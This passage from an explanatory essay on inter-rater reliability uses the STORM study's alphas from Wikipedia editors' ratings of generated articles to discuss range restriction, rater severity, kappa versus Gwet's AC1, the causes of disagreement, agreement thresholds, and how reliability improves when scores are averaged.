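The STORM paper is one of these. Its alphas would be rather respectable if they were nominal, since editors would have to choose exactly the same point on a seven-point scale far more often than chance. They are low only if they are ordinal or interval.

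### Articles of similar quality

Now suppose Ruth and Daniel score five articles that vary much more in quality. Their scores are (1, 2), (2, 4), (6, 4), (6, 7) and (7, 7), with Ruth's first. The gaps are again 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, so Do is still 2. But the ten scores run from 1 to 7, and the squared gaps in the 45 possible pairs add up to 484. De is therefore 484/45, or 10.76, and alpha is 1 − 2/10.76, or 0.81.

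The editors are no more precise than before, yet alpha has risen from 0.34 to 0.81. Statisticians call this effect range restriction: when the items being judged are similar, a coefficient of this kind falls even if the raters' errors stay the same size. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show why. With squared differences, Do is twice the variance of the scores within each article, and De is twice the variance of all the scores together. So

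alpha = 1 − (variance within articles) / (total variance)

In both sets of scores the variance within articles is 1. The total variance is 1.51 for the similar articles and 5.38 for the varied ones.

When there are few articles, a single one can greatly change alpha. In the set of similar articles, the fourth is the only one that both editors thought poor. Removing it raises Do to 2.25 and lowers De to 1.68, so alpha falls from 0.34 to −0.34. A negative alpha means that the editors' scores for the same article differed more than randomly paired scores would, which is usually due to chance in a sample this small.

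Researchers can estimate how much alpha depends on the particular sample by drawing many new samples at random from the data and recalculating alpha for each, a method called bootstrapping. In the election example, Hayes and Krippendorff drew 10,000 samples of 239 pairs of judgements and got a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around the ordinal alpha of 0.76. Shao and colleagues report no interval for STORM, whose alphas are calculated from far fewer pairs.

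Range restriction probably lowered STORM's alphas too, since the ten mean scores were close together. But the means don't prove that the individual articles were alike, and the paper doesn't report how widely the scores varied. It also doesn't give the average gap between two editors' scores, which would show whether the editors were far apart or the articles were close together.

### An editor who is always more generous

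Suppose Ruth scores four articles 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Daniel scores them 3, 4, 5 and 6, always two points higher. They put the articles in the same order, with the same distances between them, so the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their scores is a perfect 1.

Every gap is 2, so Do is 2², or 4. The eight scores form 28 pairs, whose squared gaps add up to 144, so De is 144/28, or 5.14. Alpha is 1 − 4/5.14, or 0.22.

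The whole disagreement comes from severity, a rater's tendency to score everything lower or higher than others do. If Daniel's scores were all two points lower, alpha would be 1. How much a difference in severity lowers alpha also depends on how widely the articles' scores vary. If the scores had been (1, 3), (2, 4), (4, 6) and (5, 7), the same two-point difference would have given an alpha of 0.50.

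Alpha is meant to penalise systematic disagreement as well as random disagreement. Artstein and Poesio argue that both threaten reproducibility equally, because a different panel would produce different scores. This is the right standard for a claim such as "70% of STORM's ratings for organisation were 4 or higher", because a couple of generous editors could push that percentage up.

Alpha is too strict a standard for comparing STORM with oRAG, because a constant difference in severity between editors cancels out in that comparison. Two panels could both have an alpha of 0.22, one because an editor was generous and the other because the scores were nearly random, and only the first would be useful for ranking systems. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures of the two kinds of disagreement to report alongside alpha.

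### When each editor reads only some of the articles

No editor in the STORM study read all 40 articles. A table with a row for each of the ten editors and a column for each article would have 400 cells, of which 80 contained a score. Some coefficients need a complete table, but alpha can use any column with at least two scores, no matter which editors gave them. Hayes and Krippendorff's data were also incomplete, with five readers supplying 159 of a possible 200 judgements.

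The calculation changes slightly when articles have different numbers of scores. Suppose a third editor, Ines, joins Ruth and Daniel for the five similar articles. She gives the first article a 4 and also scores a sixth article that nobody else has read. Her score for the sixth article has nothing to be compared with, so it is left out of both Do and De.

The first article now has three scores, 4, 5 and 4, which form three pairs with squared gaps of 1, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.67. Each article's average then counts in proportion to its number of scores, so that an article with three scores doesn't dominate merely because three scores make three pairs:

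Do = (3 × 0.67 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 11 = 1.82

The 11 scores that remain give a De of 2.73, and alpha is 1 − 1.82/2.73, or 0.33.

This flexibility has a drawback, because alpha treats the editors as interchangeable. If two strict editors rate one half of the articles and two generous editors rate the other half, the difference in strictness looks like a difference in quality between the halves, and alpha comes out too high. Researchers can reduce this problem by sometimes pairing a strict editor with a generous one. Shao and colleagues do not report how they paired the STORM editors.

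### How other coefficients compare

Alpha is one of many measures of agreement. Most of the others in common use start from the percentage of items on which two raters agree, and then correct it for chance with the formula

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and uses how often each rater gives each answer. If Ruth says yes to 30% of items and Daniel to 40%, they would be expected to both say yes by chance 12% of the time. Fleiss' kappa combines all the raters' answers into one distribution, so different people can rate different items, but each item must have the same number of ratings. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa. Gwet's AC1 uses a different formula for chance agreement, which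 stays low when nearly all the answers fall in one category.

Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that nominal alpha for two raters is close to Scott's pi, and so to Fleiss' version. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, states instead that this alpha is equivalent to Cohen's kappa. The practical difference between kappa and pi is usually small. In Artstein and Poesio's example of two people classifying 100 utterances with 70% agreement, Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and Scott's pi is 0.341.

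The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, which makes it a close relative of interval alpha. It has several versions. The one-way version suits studies in which different raters judge different items, and the consistency version ignores differences in severity. The table applies these measures to the three sets of scores that Ruth and Daniel gave:

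| Measure | Similar articles | Varied articles | Daniel always two points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.16 |
| Alpha, interval | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| ICC, one-way | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The first four measures count only exact matches, so they are a poor choice for a seven-point scale, although kappa and Gwet's coefficient have weighted versions that give partial credit for near misses. Interval alpha and the one-way ICC are nearly equal, and they would converge with more articles. When Daniel always rates two points higher, one version of the ICC gives 0.25 and another gives perfect agreement. An ICC is therefore incomplete without its version, just as an alpha is incomplete without its distance.

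An ICC can also describe the average of several raters' scores instead of a single rater's. For the similar articles, the one-way ICC is 0.37 for one editor's score and 0.53 for the average of Ruth's and Daniel's. Studies that use averages sometimes report only the ICC for the average, which makes agreement look better than it should when compared with another study's alpha.

Cronbach's alpha is a different statistic that measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together. It would be 1 for the scores in the last column.

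### High agreement with a low kappa

The choice of coefficient matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to assess peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the reviews were by people and some were by AI models. The scientists judged each criticism in a review separately, starting with whether it was correct. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms independently:

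| Author of the criticism | Criticisms judged twice | Agreement on correctness | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewer | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The same verdicts on the human reviewers' criticisms give a kappa barely above chance and an AC1 close to what many researchers would call excellent.

This is because the scientists considered most of the criticisms correct. If both scientists in a pair marked the same share as correct, the published figures imply a share of about 90%. Two people who each said "correct" at that rate without reading anything would agree on about 82.6% of items. The scientists' agreement of 84.7% is only slightly better, so kappa is (84.7 − 82.6) / (100 − 82.6), or 0.12. Nominal alpha would be almost the same.

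When there are two categories and both raters use them in the same proportions, AC1's chance agreement is 100% minus kappa's, which gives 17.4% here. AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some of the items, and that lopsided verdicts are a sign of little guessing. Its value here is (84.7 − 17.4) / (100 − 17.4), or 0.81.

Kim and colleagues treat AC1 as the main measure and describe the agreement on correctness as almost perfect. They call the low kappa an instance of the "kappa paradox". Artstein and Poesio defend the low value, arguing that reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is rare, the test is whether they agree about which items belong to it.

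The figures for human and AI criticisms support Artstein and Poesio. If we again assume equal shares, the two scientists agreed that about 11 of the human criticisms were incorrect and split on 87. When one scientist called a human criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 20% of the time. For AI criticisms, they agreed that about 25 were incorrect and split on 42, so the figure was about 54%. Kappa reflects this difference, at 0.47 for AI criticisms and 0.12 for human ones, but AC1 barely does, at 0.84 and 0.81.

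AC1 still indicates how often a second scientist would confirm a typical verdict. It is less useful for finding faulty criticisms, which is usually why people check.

Range restriction and the kappa paradox are the same effect in different kinds of data. When most criticisms are correct, or most articles are equally good, the disagreement expected by chance is small, so a few real disagreements are enough to lower the coefficient. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), expert reviewers checked a chatbot's answers for invented content. They gave the same verdict on 74% of answers, but Fleiss' kappa was negative. Expert editors who answer yes-or-no questions about citations would produce similar data whenever most citations are sound.

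*BanTMedQA* (2026), which describes a set of medical questions in Bangla, reports an extreme case. Two raters each approved 95.0% of the question-and-answer pairs. They agreed 90.4% of the time, against 90.5% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.011, while AC1 was 0.894. The reporting is more open than in most papers, since it includes both coefficients and the full counts and does not claim high agreement beyond chance.

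## Why do experts agree so little about long articles?

Articles of similar quality and editors who differ in severity both lower alpha, and either could have affected the STORM study. Neither explains why two editors who read the same article see different faults in it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a rating as a measurement that contains error, and split the error into parts:

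rating = true value + difficulty of the item + lasting tendency of the rater + passing lapse

Suppose the Marram Point article deserves a 5 for verifiability. Its sources contradict each other about the 1903 storm, which would trouble any editor. Daniel always wants two sources for a death, so he marks it down. Ruth reads it late at night, after four other articles, and overlooks a bad footnote. Chew and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which each rater has their own true value. That version seems to fit organisation better, since there can be several good ways to organise the same article.

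If lapses cause a low alpha, the scores are partly random, but if the editors have different standards, each score may be an accurate record of one person's opinion. A study like STORM's, in which each editor scores each article only once, can't separate a lasting tendency from a lapse.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Researchers can measure lapses by asking people to judge the same thing twice, but they rarely do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. They then had crowdworkers in the United States label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, deciding for example whether a post was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. Sixteen people finished both rounds.

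When workers answered the same question twice, they gave the same answer in 74.2% of cases. The most consistent worker repeated 81.5% of their answers. Two different workers agreed in 66.7% of cases.

Workers disagreed with themselves 25.8% of the time and with each other 33.3% of the time. Two workers with identical leanings would still disagree about as often as one worker disagrees with themselves. So by this rough estimate, lasting differences between people account for the other 7.5 points, less than a quarter of the disagreement.

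Expert editors would probably be more consistent with their own earlier ratings than the crowdworkers were. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, where people are most likely to change their minds. Crowdworkers may also pay less attention than a volunteer with years of editing experience. But an editor choosing among seven points has more ways to be inconsistent than a worker choosing between two or three labels.

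Abercrombie and colleagues proposed diagnosing a task by how well raters agree with each other and with themselves. If raters disagree with each other but are consistent with themselves, they probably hold different but stable views. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the task is ambiguous or difficult, or the raters are careless. The idea is sensible, but it failed its first test. Two postdoctoral researchers read the texts and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels did not predict how well the raters had agreed, and their own agreement on the labels was low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

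### Two careful editors who check different footnotes

Chew and colleagues note that longer and denser texts take more effort to judge, so judges tend to make more errors, though they tested their model on short texts. Two careful editors can also disagree about a long article because they have checked different parts of it.

Suppose three of the thirty footnotes in the Marram Point article don't support their sentences. Ruth and Daniel each check six footnotes, picked at random. Each has a 50% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones. So half the time, one editor finds a fault and the other finds none, even though they have the same standards and take the same care. Real editors choose claims that seem doubtful or important, which makes them more likely to check the same ones. But Hwang and colleagues' experts checked only five to eight central claims per report, so a good deal of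 this luck must remain.

### Vague instructions

Raters also disagree when the instructions allow more than one reading. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and independently sorted 100 texts for each, following written rules and never discussing hard cases. Texts that divided the three researchers also tended to divide the 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models given the same tasks. If carelessness had caused most of the disagreement, it would have been spread more evenly across the texts. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, the human raters agreed more.

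Sorting a text into one of two categories is much simpler than scoring an article, but STORM's rubric has similar gaps. For example, it is vague about invented connections. Clearer descriptions of each score would presumably remove some of the disagreement.

Clearer rules can make scores less useful, though. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a rule such as counting a keyword is easy to replicate but usually captures the concept badly. If the rubric told Ruth and Daniel to score organisation by counting headings, they would agree perfectly, but their scores would be nearly useless as a measure of organisation.

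### Disagreement that new guidelines did not remove

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* that some disagreement about language comes from "ineliminable factors". Their evidence is a series of experiments, which Amidei's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2021), describes in detail. Judges read a paragraph from Wikipedia and rated reading-comprehension questions about it, some written by people and some altered or generated by a program. After each round, the judges discussed every disagreement and the researchers rewrote the guidelines. There were four rounds, with four judges in the first three and seven in the last.

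Amidei gives the share of questions on which the judges disagreed in the first three rounds:

| Criterion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 50% | 46% | Dropped |
| Relevance to the paragraph | 30% | 23% | Not given |
| Grammar and fluency together | 46% | 40% | Split into the three below |
| Fluency | | | 43% |
| Comprehensibility | | | 20% |
| Grammar | | | 16% |

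Each of these rounds had 30 questions, so the improvement from the first to the second amounts to one or two questions per criterion. Even that may not be due to better guidelines, because the questions were new each time and the scale for grammar and fluency was one point shorter in the second round, which leaves less room to disagree. The third round, which rated grammar on its own scale, is more informative. The judges agreed fairly well about grammar, and most of the disagreement was about fluency.

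The discussions showed why the judges disagreed. Some British judges marked down a question that ended "in what city?" because they would have written "which". One garbled question, "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?", made sense only to judges who knew the television series *Doctor Who*. Another asked where a French translation of the scriptures was first published, but the paragraph said only where it was printed, and judges disagreed about whether that answered the question.

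Amidei lists five causes of disagreement that can't be removed: style and taste, background knowledge, personal assumptions, common-sense inference and attention to detail. Attention to detail seems out of place among them. Some judges failed to notice that a question about the Palace of the Four Winds called it the "Palace of Four Windows", a mistake that a second reading would have caught. Amidei counts distraction and misread guidelines separately, as ordinary error. For example, one judge called a sentence ungrammatical because they preferred British English, though the instructions said that such differences should not count even against fluency.

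Differences in taste and knowledge are harder to remove, and both matter more in an article than in a single question. An editor who follows rugby may find an article on an Australian football final clear, while one who has never watched either sport may not be able to follow it. The case that disagreement is "ineliminable" is therefore good for fluency but rather weak for grammar. It also rests on a small number of judges and four attempts at writing guidelines.

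Amidei and colleagues also warn that researchers who pursue higher agreement above all else could end up rewarding text that is less like natural human language. This is a fair concern about style, but it applies less to verifiability, because a source either contains a claim or doesn't.

### Readers with different priorities

If experts hold different standards, each reader's choices should follow a pattern. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such patterns in five existing collections of ratings, with 101 readers and 1,471 stories written by people or language models. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a separate statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader had scored higher, based on the differences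 in these features. They used the features each model relied on most to estimate that reader's priorities.

The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly business students and crowdworkers, gave most weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to the range of themes, the rhythm of sentences and changes in feeling. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification, and that differences between readers explain why some studies find that people prefer machine-written stories and others find the opposite.

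That goes further than the evidence, because the five collections had different stories as well as different readers. The business students compared a small model with average human writers, and preferred the model's text 57.6% of the time. In one of the collections that critics judged, the human stories came from *The New Yorker*, and the critics preferred a machine-written story 2.2% of the time. Any reader might have preferred those human stories. The estimated priorities have the same problem, since a model can learn that a reader cares about vocabulary only if the stories differ in vocabulary.

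Evidence from the ten literature students avoids this problem. They all rated stories from the same collection of 65, yet they fell into both groups. But each story had two raters, so a student read about 13 stories on average, which is very few for estimating the weights of 17 features. Individual priorities are a plausible explanation, and they fit Hwang and colleagues' finding that each expert's rankings followed different criteria, but neither study had many people judge the same long texts.

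### Sixty years of essay marking

Research on marking student essays has come closer to that design. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers let the readers grade as they saw fit, to see how their opinions differed.

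Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine. These counts can exaggerate disagreement, because with 53 readers a single unusual grade is enough to raise the count. The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a better guide. It is about the middle of the range of STORM's alphas, though an alpha for these readers might have been lower, because a correlation ignores how severely each reader grades. Similarity among the papers can't explain the low correlation, because the students' ability varied widely.

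Diederich and colleagues then looked for groups of readers who graded alike. They found a substantial core of agreement about general merit, and five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences in standards. But more than half of the variation in grades was random or specific to one reader. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so sharing a profession did little to create a shared standard.

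The schools may be less solid than they sound. In an earlier study with 20 readers and 38 essays, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) also found a large common factor, along with three weak groupings that they thought might be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation in the 1961 study, which had far more essays. Neither result suggests that editors divide neatly into camps. A reader's ratings seem to reflect a fair amount that everybody shares, a little that a few like-minded readers share, and a great deal that is personal or accidental. The 1961 figure does not separate the personal from the accidental.

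### Law and the arts

Agreement also depends on what the article is about. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed with one another 71.4% of the time. All three experts on a pair made the same choice in 57.8% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Their kappa was 0.428 (95% interval 0.412 to 0.444).

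The researchers did more than most to prevent careless and vague judgements. Every expert had at least a master's degree and had to match the agreed answers on 16 of 20 practice pairs to take part. In the instructions, the researchers asked experts to read both reports in full, warned them against favouring length or heavy formatting, and ranked the criteria for hard cases, with answering the question first and coherence last. They paused experts who did badly on hidden test pairs. Even so, two experts disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs. One reason is that the researchers kept only the two best reports for each question, so many of the choices were close.

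The kappas differed by topic. Because the experts had to choose one report, chance agreement was about 50%, and each kappa converts roughly into a percentage:

| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Pairs on which two experts agreed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

The researchers say the pattern arises because law and science are easier to verify, while daily life and the arts are more subjective. This is a reasonable guess, since a report on a regulation can get the regulation wrong, whereas two good reports on a painter may differ mainly in emphasis. But the reports on law may have differed more in quality, which would also make them easier to tell apart. The results of Xu and colleagues' study don't fit the pattern well either, since the experts agreed most about history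 and least about economics.

The effect is also modest. Experts agree about eight percentage points more often on legal pairs than on arts pairs, and they still disagree about one legal pair in four. The sample is large enough to make the gap credible, unless it included very few arts pairs. If a tenth of the pairs were from the arts, the margin of error on their kappa would be about ±0.05.

### Verifiability and organisation in the STORM study

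The same idea might explain why the Wikipedia editors agreed most about verifiability, with an alpha of 0.388, and least about organisation, with 0.221. An editor can check verifiability by comparing a sentence with its source, and the study's web application must have made that quicker. Organisation has no such check, and one editor may want a typhoon's history in date order while another wants a section for each country it struck.

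There is some support for this elsewhere. Amidei's judges disagreed far less about grammar, which has rules, than about fluency. Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, had 27 experienced editors from European public broadcasters rate 30 news articles on four criteria. Reliability was highest for in-depth analysis, at 0.942, and lowest for whether a story was forward-looking, at 0.747. (These are intraclass correlations for the average of many editors. If 15 editors contributed to each average, the figures for a single editor would be about 0.52 and 0.16.)

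Mel and Noir attribute the low figure to how subjective the forward-looking criterion is. But nearly half of the editors' scores on that criterion were 0, while their scores for in-depth analysis were spread across the scale, so range restriction may explain part of the gap.

The STORM figures conflict more directly with the explanation that checkable criteria produce agreement. Interest, surely the criterion most open to taste, had the second-highest alpha, 0.349. That was slightly above coverage and well above relevance, both of which an editor can judge against the subject of the article. If the explanation were right, interest should have come last. Verifiability was also the criterion on which two editors were most likely to have checked different passages.

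Perhaps the articles simply differed more in verifiability than in organisation, but nobody can check without the individual scores.

The differences in agreement between criteria may equally be chance. With 40 pairs of scores, an alpha of around 0.3 has a standard error of roughly 0.15. If the editors agreed equally well on all five criteria, five independent estimates with that much error would typically differ by about 0.34 from highest to lowest. The actual gap, between verifiability and organisation, is 0.17. The estimates are not independent, since the same editors scored the same articles on every criterion, and this would make the expected gap smaller. Even if it halved the expected gap, chance alone would typically produce a gap as large as the actual one.

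## What can be concluded when alpha lies between 0.2 and 0.4?

An alpha between 0.2 and 0.4 is too low to trust the score that one or two editors gave a particular article. A comparison between two systems may still be reliable, because averaging many scores cancels some of the differences between editors. All five of STORM's alphas lie in this range, from 0.221 for organisation to 0.388 for verifiability. They are unacceptable by one common standard and "fair" by another.

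### Two standards and their origins

Krippendorff set the stricter standard. He recommends that researchers aim for an alpha of 1, reject data below 0.667, and in most cases treat data as reliable from 0.800, according to *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page in the manual for ATLAS.ti, a program for analysing interviews and documents. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reproduces an older version of the rule, under which values between 0.667 and 0.800 support tentative conclusions.

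The rule comes from content analysis, in which researchers treat trained coders' labels for newspaper stories as facts about those stories. Hayes and Krippendorff hold that researchers must demonstrate reliability before they trust any conclusion from such data. The coders' written instructions make one label correct for most stories, but there is no correct score for an editor to give when rating how interesting an article is.

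The word "fair" comes from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists each used patient records to sort 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none.

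The two neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The published counts give kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, so Landis and Koch's label "fair" originally described two specialists who disagreed on the class of more than half of their patients. Landis and Koch call the divisions of their scale "clearly arbitrary". According to a handbook chapter from AgreeStat, the scale has nevertheless become one of the most widely used, and standards of agreement should be expected to differ between fields.

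Landis and Koch's labels also fit STORM badly because they were designed for kappa, which in its basic form counts only exact matches. Ruth's and Daniel's scores gave an alpha of 0.03 ("slight") counting only exact matches and 0.34 ("fair") with the interval distance. The intraclass correlation is more similar to interval alpha than kappa is, and James reports that psychologists and medical researchers often want it above 0.75. STORM's alphas are well below that.

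### The case for strictness

If a result depends on which editors took part, other researchers may not be able to reproduce it. Suppose an editor's severity typically differs from the average by one point. The mean severity of a ten-editor panel would then typically differ from the average by about 0.3 points (1 divided by the square root of 10). With another ten editors, STORM's 4.00 for organisation could easily have been 3.7 or 4.3, and the share of "good" ratings would have changed too.

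Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers unsure what they are analysing. For example, researchers who attribute every low alpha in editors' scores to the subjectivity of writing would not discover when the editors had hardly thought about structure.

Strictness has a high price, though. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on text generation from 2008 to 2018 and found that only 24 reported any agreement figure. Five of the 24 used Krippendorff's alpha, with an average of 0.62 and a range from 0.37 to 0.90. Under the 0.667 rule, researchers would have to discard most of the evaluations that reported agreement, while the 111 papers that reported nothing would escape the test. STORM's alphas are low even in this company, since four of the five are below the lowest alpha in the review. (The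 comparison is rough, because the tasks and probably the distances differed.)

### Reporting correlation as well as agreement

Amidei and colleagues recommend that researchers report a correlation coefficient beside the agreement coefficient. They reason that two people can hold different and equally valid opinions about a text, so it is useful to know whether each judge's scores follow a consistent pattern relative to the others'.

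Krippendorff objects to correlation because it can be perfect even when editors give different scores, as it was when Daniel scored every article two points higher than Ruth. His objection applies when claiming that an article deserves a 5, which requires editors to agree on the score. Correlation is still appropriate for claiming that one article is better than another, because editors only need to rank the articles in the same order.

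The best example in *Agreement is overrated* is a set of 5,822 sentences describing photographs, which three experts scored from 1 to 4 for accuracy. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, below Krippendorff's minimum. But when the experts disagreed, the second systematically scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second. The correlation was 0.98, so someone who only wanted to rank the descriptions could reasonably use the data.

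That correlation is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which tends to be higher than other coefficients, as Amidei and colleagues acknowledge. To calculate it, researchers count the pairs of items that two judges put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders, leaving out any pair that either judge scored as equal. Gamma is the first count minus the second, divided by their sum.

Gamma ignores ties, which can make it almost meaningless in a small study. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each judge whether ten articles are neutral. Ruth rejects one article and Daniel rejects five, including Ruth's. They disagree about four of the ten and kappa is 0.20, but gamma is 1 because they never put two articles in opposite orders. If Ruth had instead rejected an article that Daniel accepted, gamma would have been −1. Even if she had picked her article at random, there would have been an even chance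 that gamma was 1.

One of the three case studies has this weakness. Three native English speakers judged the fluency of ten questions, yes or no, and reached a gamma of 1 with a kappa below 0.4. In another, two judges had a gamma of −1 on one criterion, and Amidei and colleagues note that the average would rise to 0.72 if they ignored the minus sign. But judges who rank everything in opposite orders do not agree in a way that helps compare systems. The recommendation is sound for a large study with a stricter correlation, but it would not have helped much with STORM. If the work was spread evenly, two editors had at most eight articles in common, which is too few for a stable correlation.

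### Comparing two panels

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, reject fixed thresholds for subjective tasks. They cite agreement of 0.2 to 0.4, the same range as STORM's, for judgements of whether online comments are toxic, and 0.3 to 0.5 for comparisons of user preference. Instead, they propose having a second panel judge the same items and checking whether the two panels agree with each other as well as the members of each panel agree among themselves.

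Wong and colleagues measure agreement between two panels with a cross-kappa, which compares each rater in one panel with each rater in the other and corrects for chance. If the panels are equivalent, the cross-kappa should be about as high as the agreement within each panel, even when that is low. They therefore divide it by the square root of the product of the two within-panel agreement values. The result, the normalised cross-kappa, is close to 1 when the second panel reproduces the first, and it approximates the correlation the two panels' average scores would have without random error.

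They tested the method with four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur:

| Emotion | Panels | Agreement inside each panel | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

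Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed well with each other about which faces showed contentment, but they saw it in different faces from the raters in Mexico City. They also had no discernible agreement with the raters in Budapest, so perhaps they understood the label differently. A panel can therefore pass a threshold of 0.6 and still produce results that do not carry over to other panels. Within the Mexico City and Budapest panels, raters hardly agreed with each other about awe, yet the two panels' results were fairly similar.

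This is good evidence that thresholds can mislead in both directions. Researchers whose study has a low alpha still have to collect a second set of judgements to find out whether the threshold is misleading in their case. Nobody has published scores from a second panel of Wikipedia editors for the same STORM articles. Ten editors who volunteered through the same channels might share tastes that other editors lack, as the raters in Kuala Lumpur seem to have.

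### What averaging does for reliability

Alpha measures the reliability of single editors' scores, but researchers usually report averages. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue that researchers who use averages should also report the reliability of the averages, which is higher. They collected 13 crowdworker scores for the similarity of each of 353 word pairs, then repeated the exercise. Alpha was 0.574 between single scores from the two rounds and 0.940 between the averages of 13 scores.

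Researchers can predict this improvement with the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910:

reliability of an average of k scores = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one score. With r at 0.574 and k at 13, the formula gives 0.946, very close to the observed figure. It assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent, and it applies to the intraclass correlation. Interval alpha is nearly equal to the one-way version of that, so the formula should work for STORM if Shao and colleagues used the interval distance.

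The table's third column gives a 95% interval for alpha, assuming each figure covers all 40 articles. The fourth gives the predicted reliability of the average of two editors' scores, as the study collected scores from only two editors per article.

| Criterion | Alpha | 95% interval | Average of two editors | Editors needed for 0.667 | Editors needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.349 | 0.05 to 0.59 | 0.52 | 4 | 8 |
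| Organisation | 0.221 | −0.09 to 0.49 | 0.36 | 8 | 15 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | −0.05 to 0.52 | 0.41 | 6 | 12 |
| Coverage | 0.346 | 0.05 to 0.59 | 0.51 | 4 | 8 |
| Verifiability | 0.388 | 0.09 to 0.62 | 0.56 | 4 | 7 |

The reliability of the two-editor averages is below 0.667 in every case, so the scores of individual articles are weak evidence. Suppose two editors gave one article an average of 6 for organisation, when the mean over all 40 articles was about 3.6. With a reliability of 0.36, the best estimate of the average a very large panel would give is 3.6 plus 36% of the difference, or about 4.5, so most of the article's lead over the mean would probably disappear with more editors.

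The intervals are wide, and those for organisation and relevance include 0, so two editors' scores for the same article could have been unrelated on those criteria. All five upper limits are below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, though, so chance is unlikely to explain why alpha fell short of it. The uncertainty is probably greater than the table shows, because the 40 articles covered only 20 subjects and each editor scored several of them.

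This uncertainty carries over to the editor counts. For interest, reaching 0.8 would take nearly 80 editors at the bottom of the interval and three at the top. The figures of 7 to 15 are evidence that two editors per article were too few, but they are too uncertain to use as a plan for the next study.

Wong and Paritosh anticipate the objection that researchers could hide vague instructions by recruiting more raters. They recommend publishing both the single-rater figure, which describes the rating process, and the figure for the averages that people use. They leave open whether Landis and Koch's labels, or any similar cutoffs, should apply to averages. Averaging can't correct a mistake the raters share, such as failing to open the footnotes.

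### Why a comparison can survive low agreement

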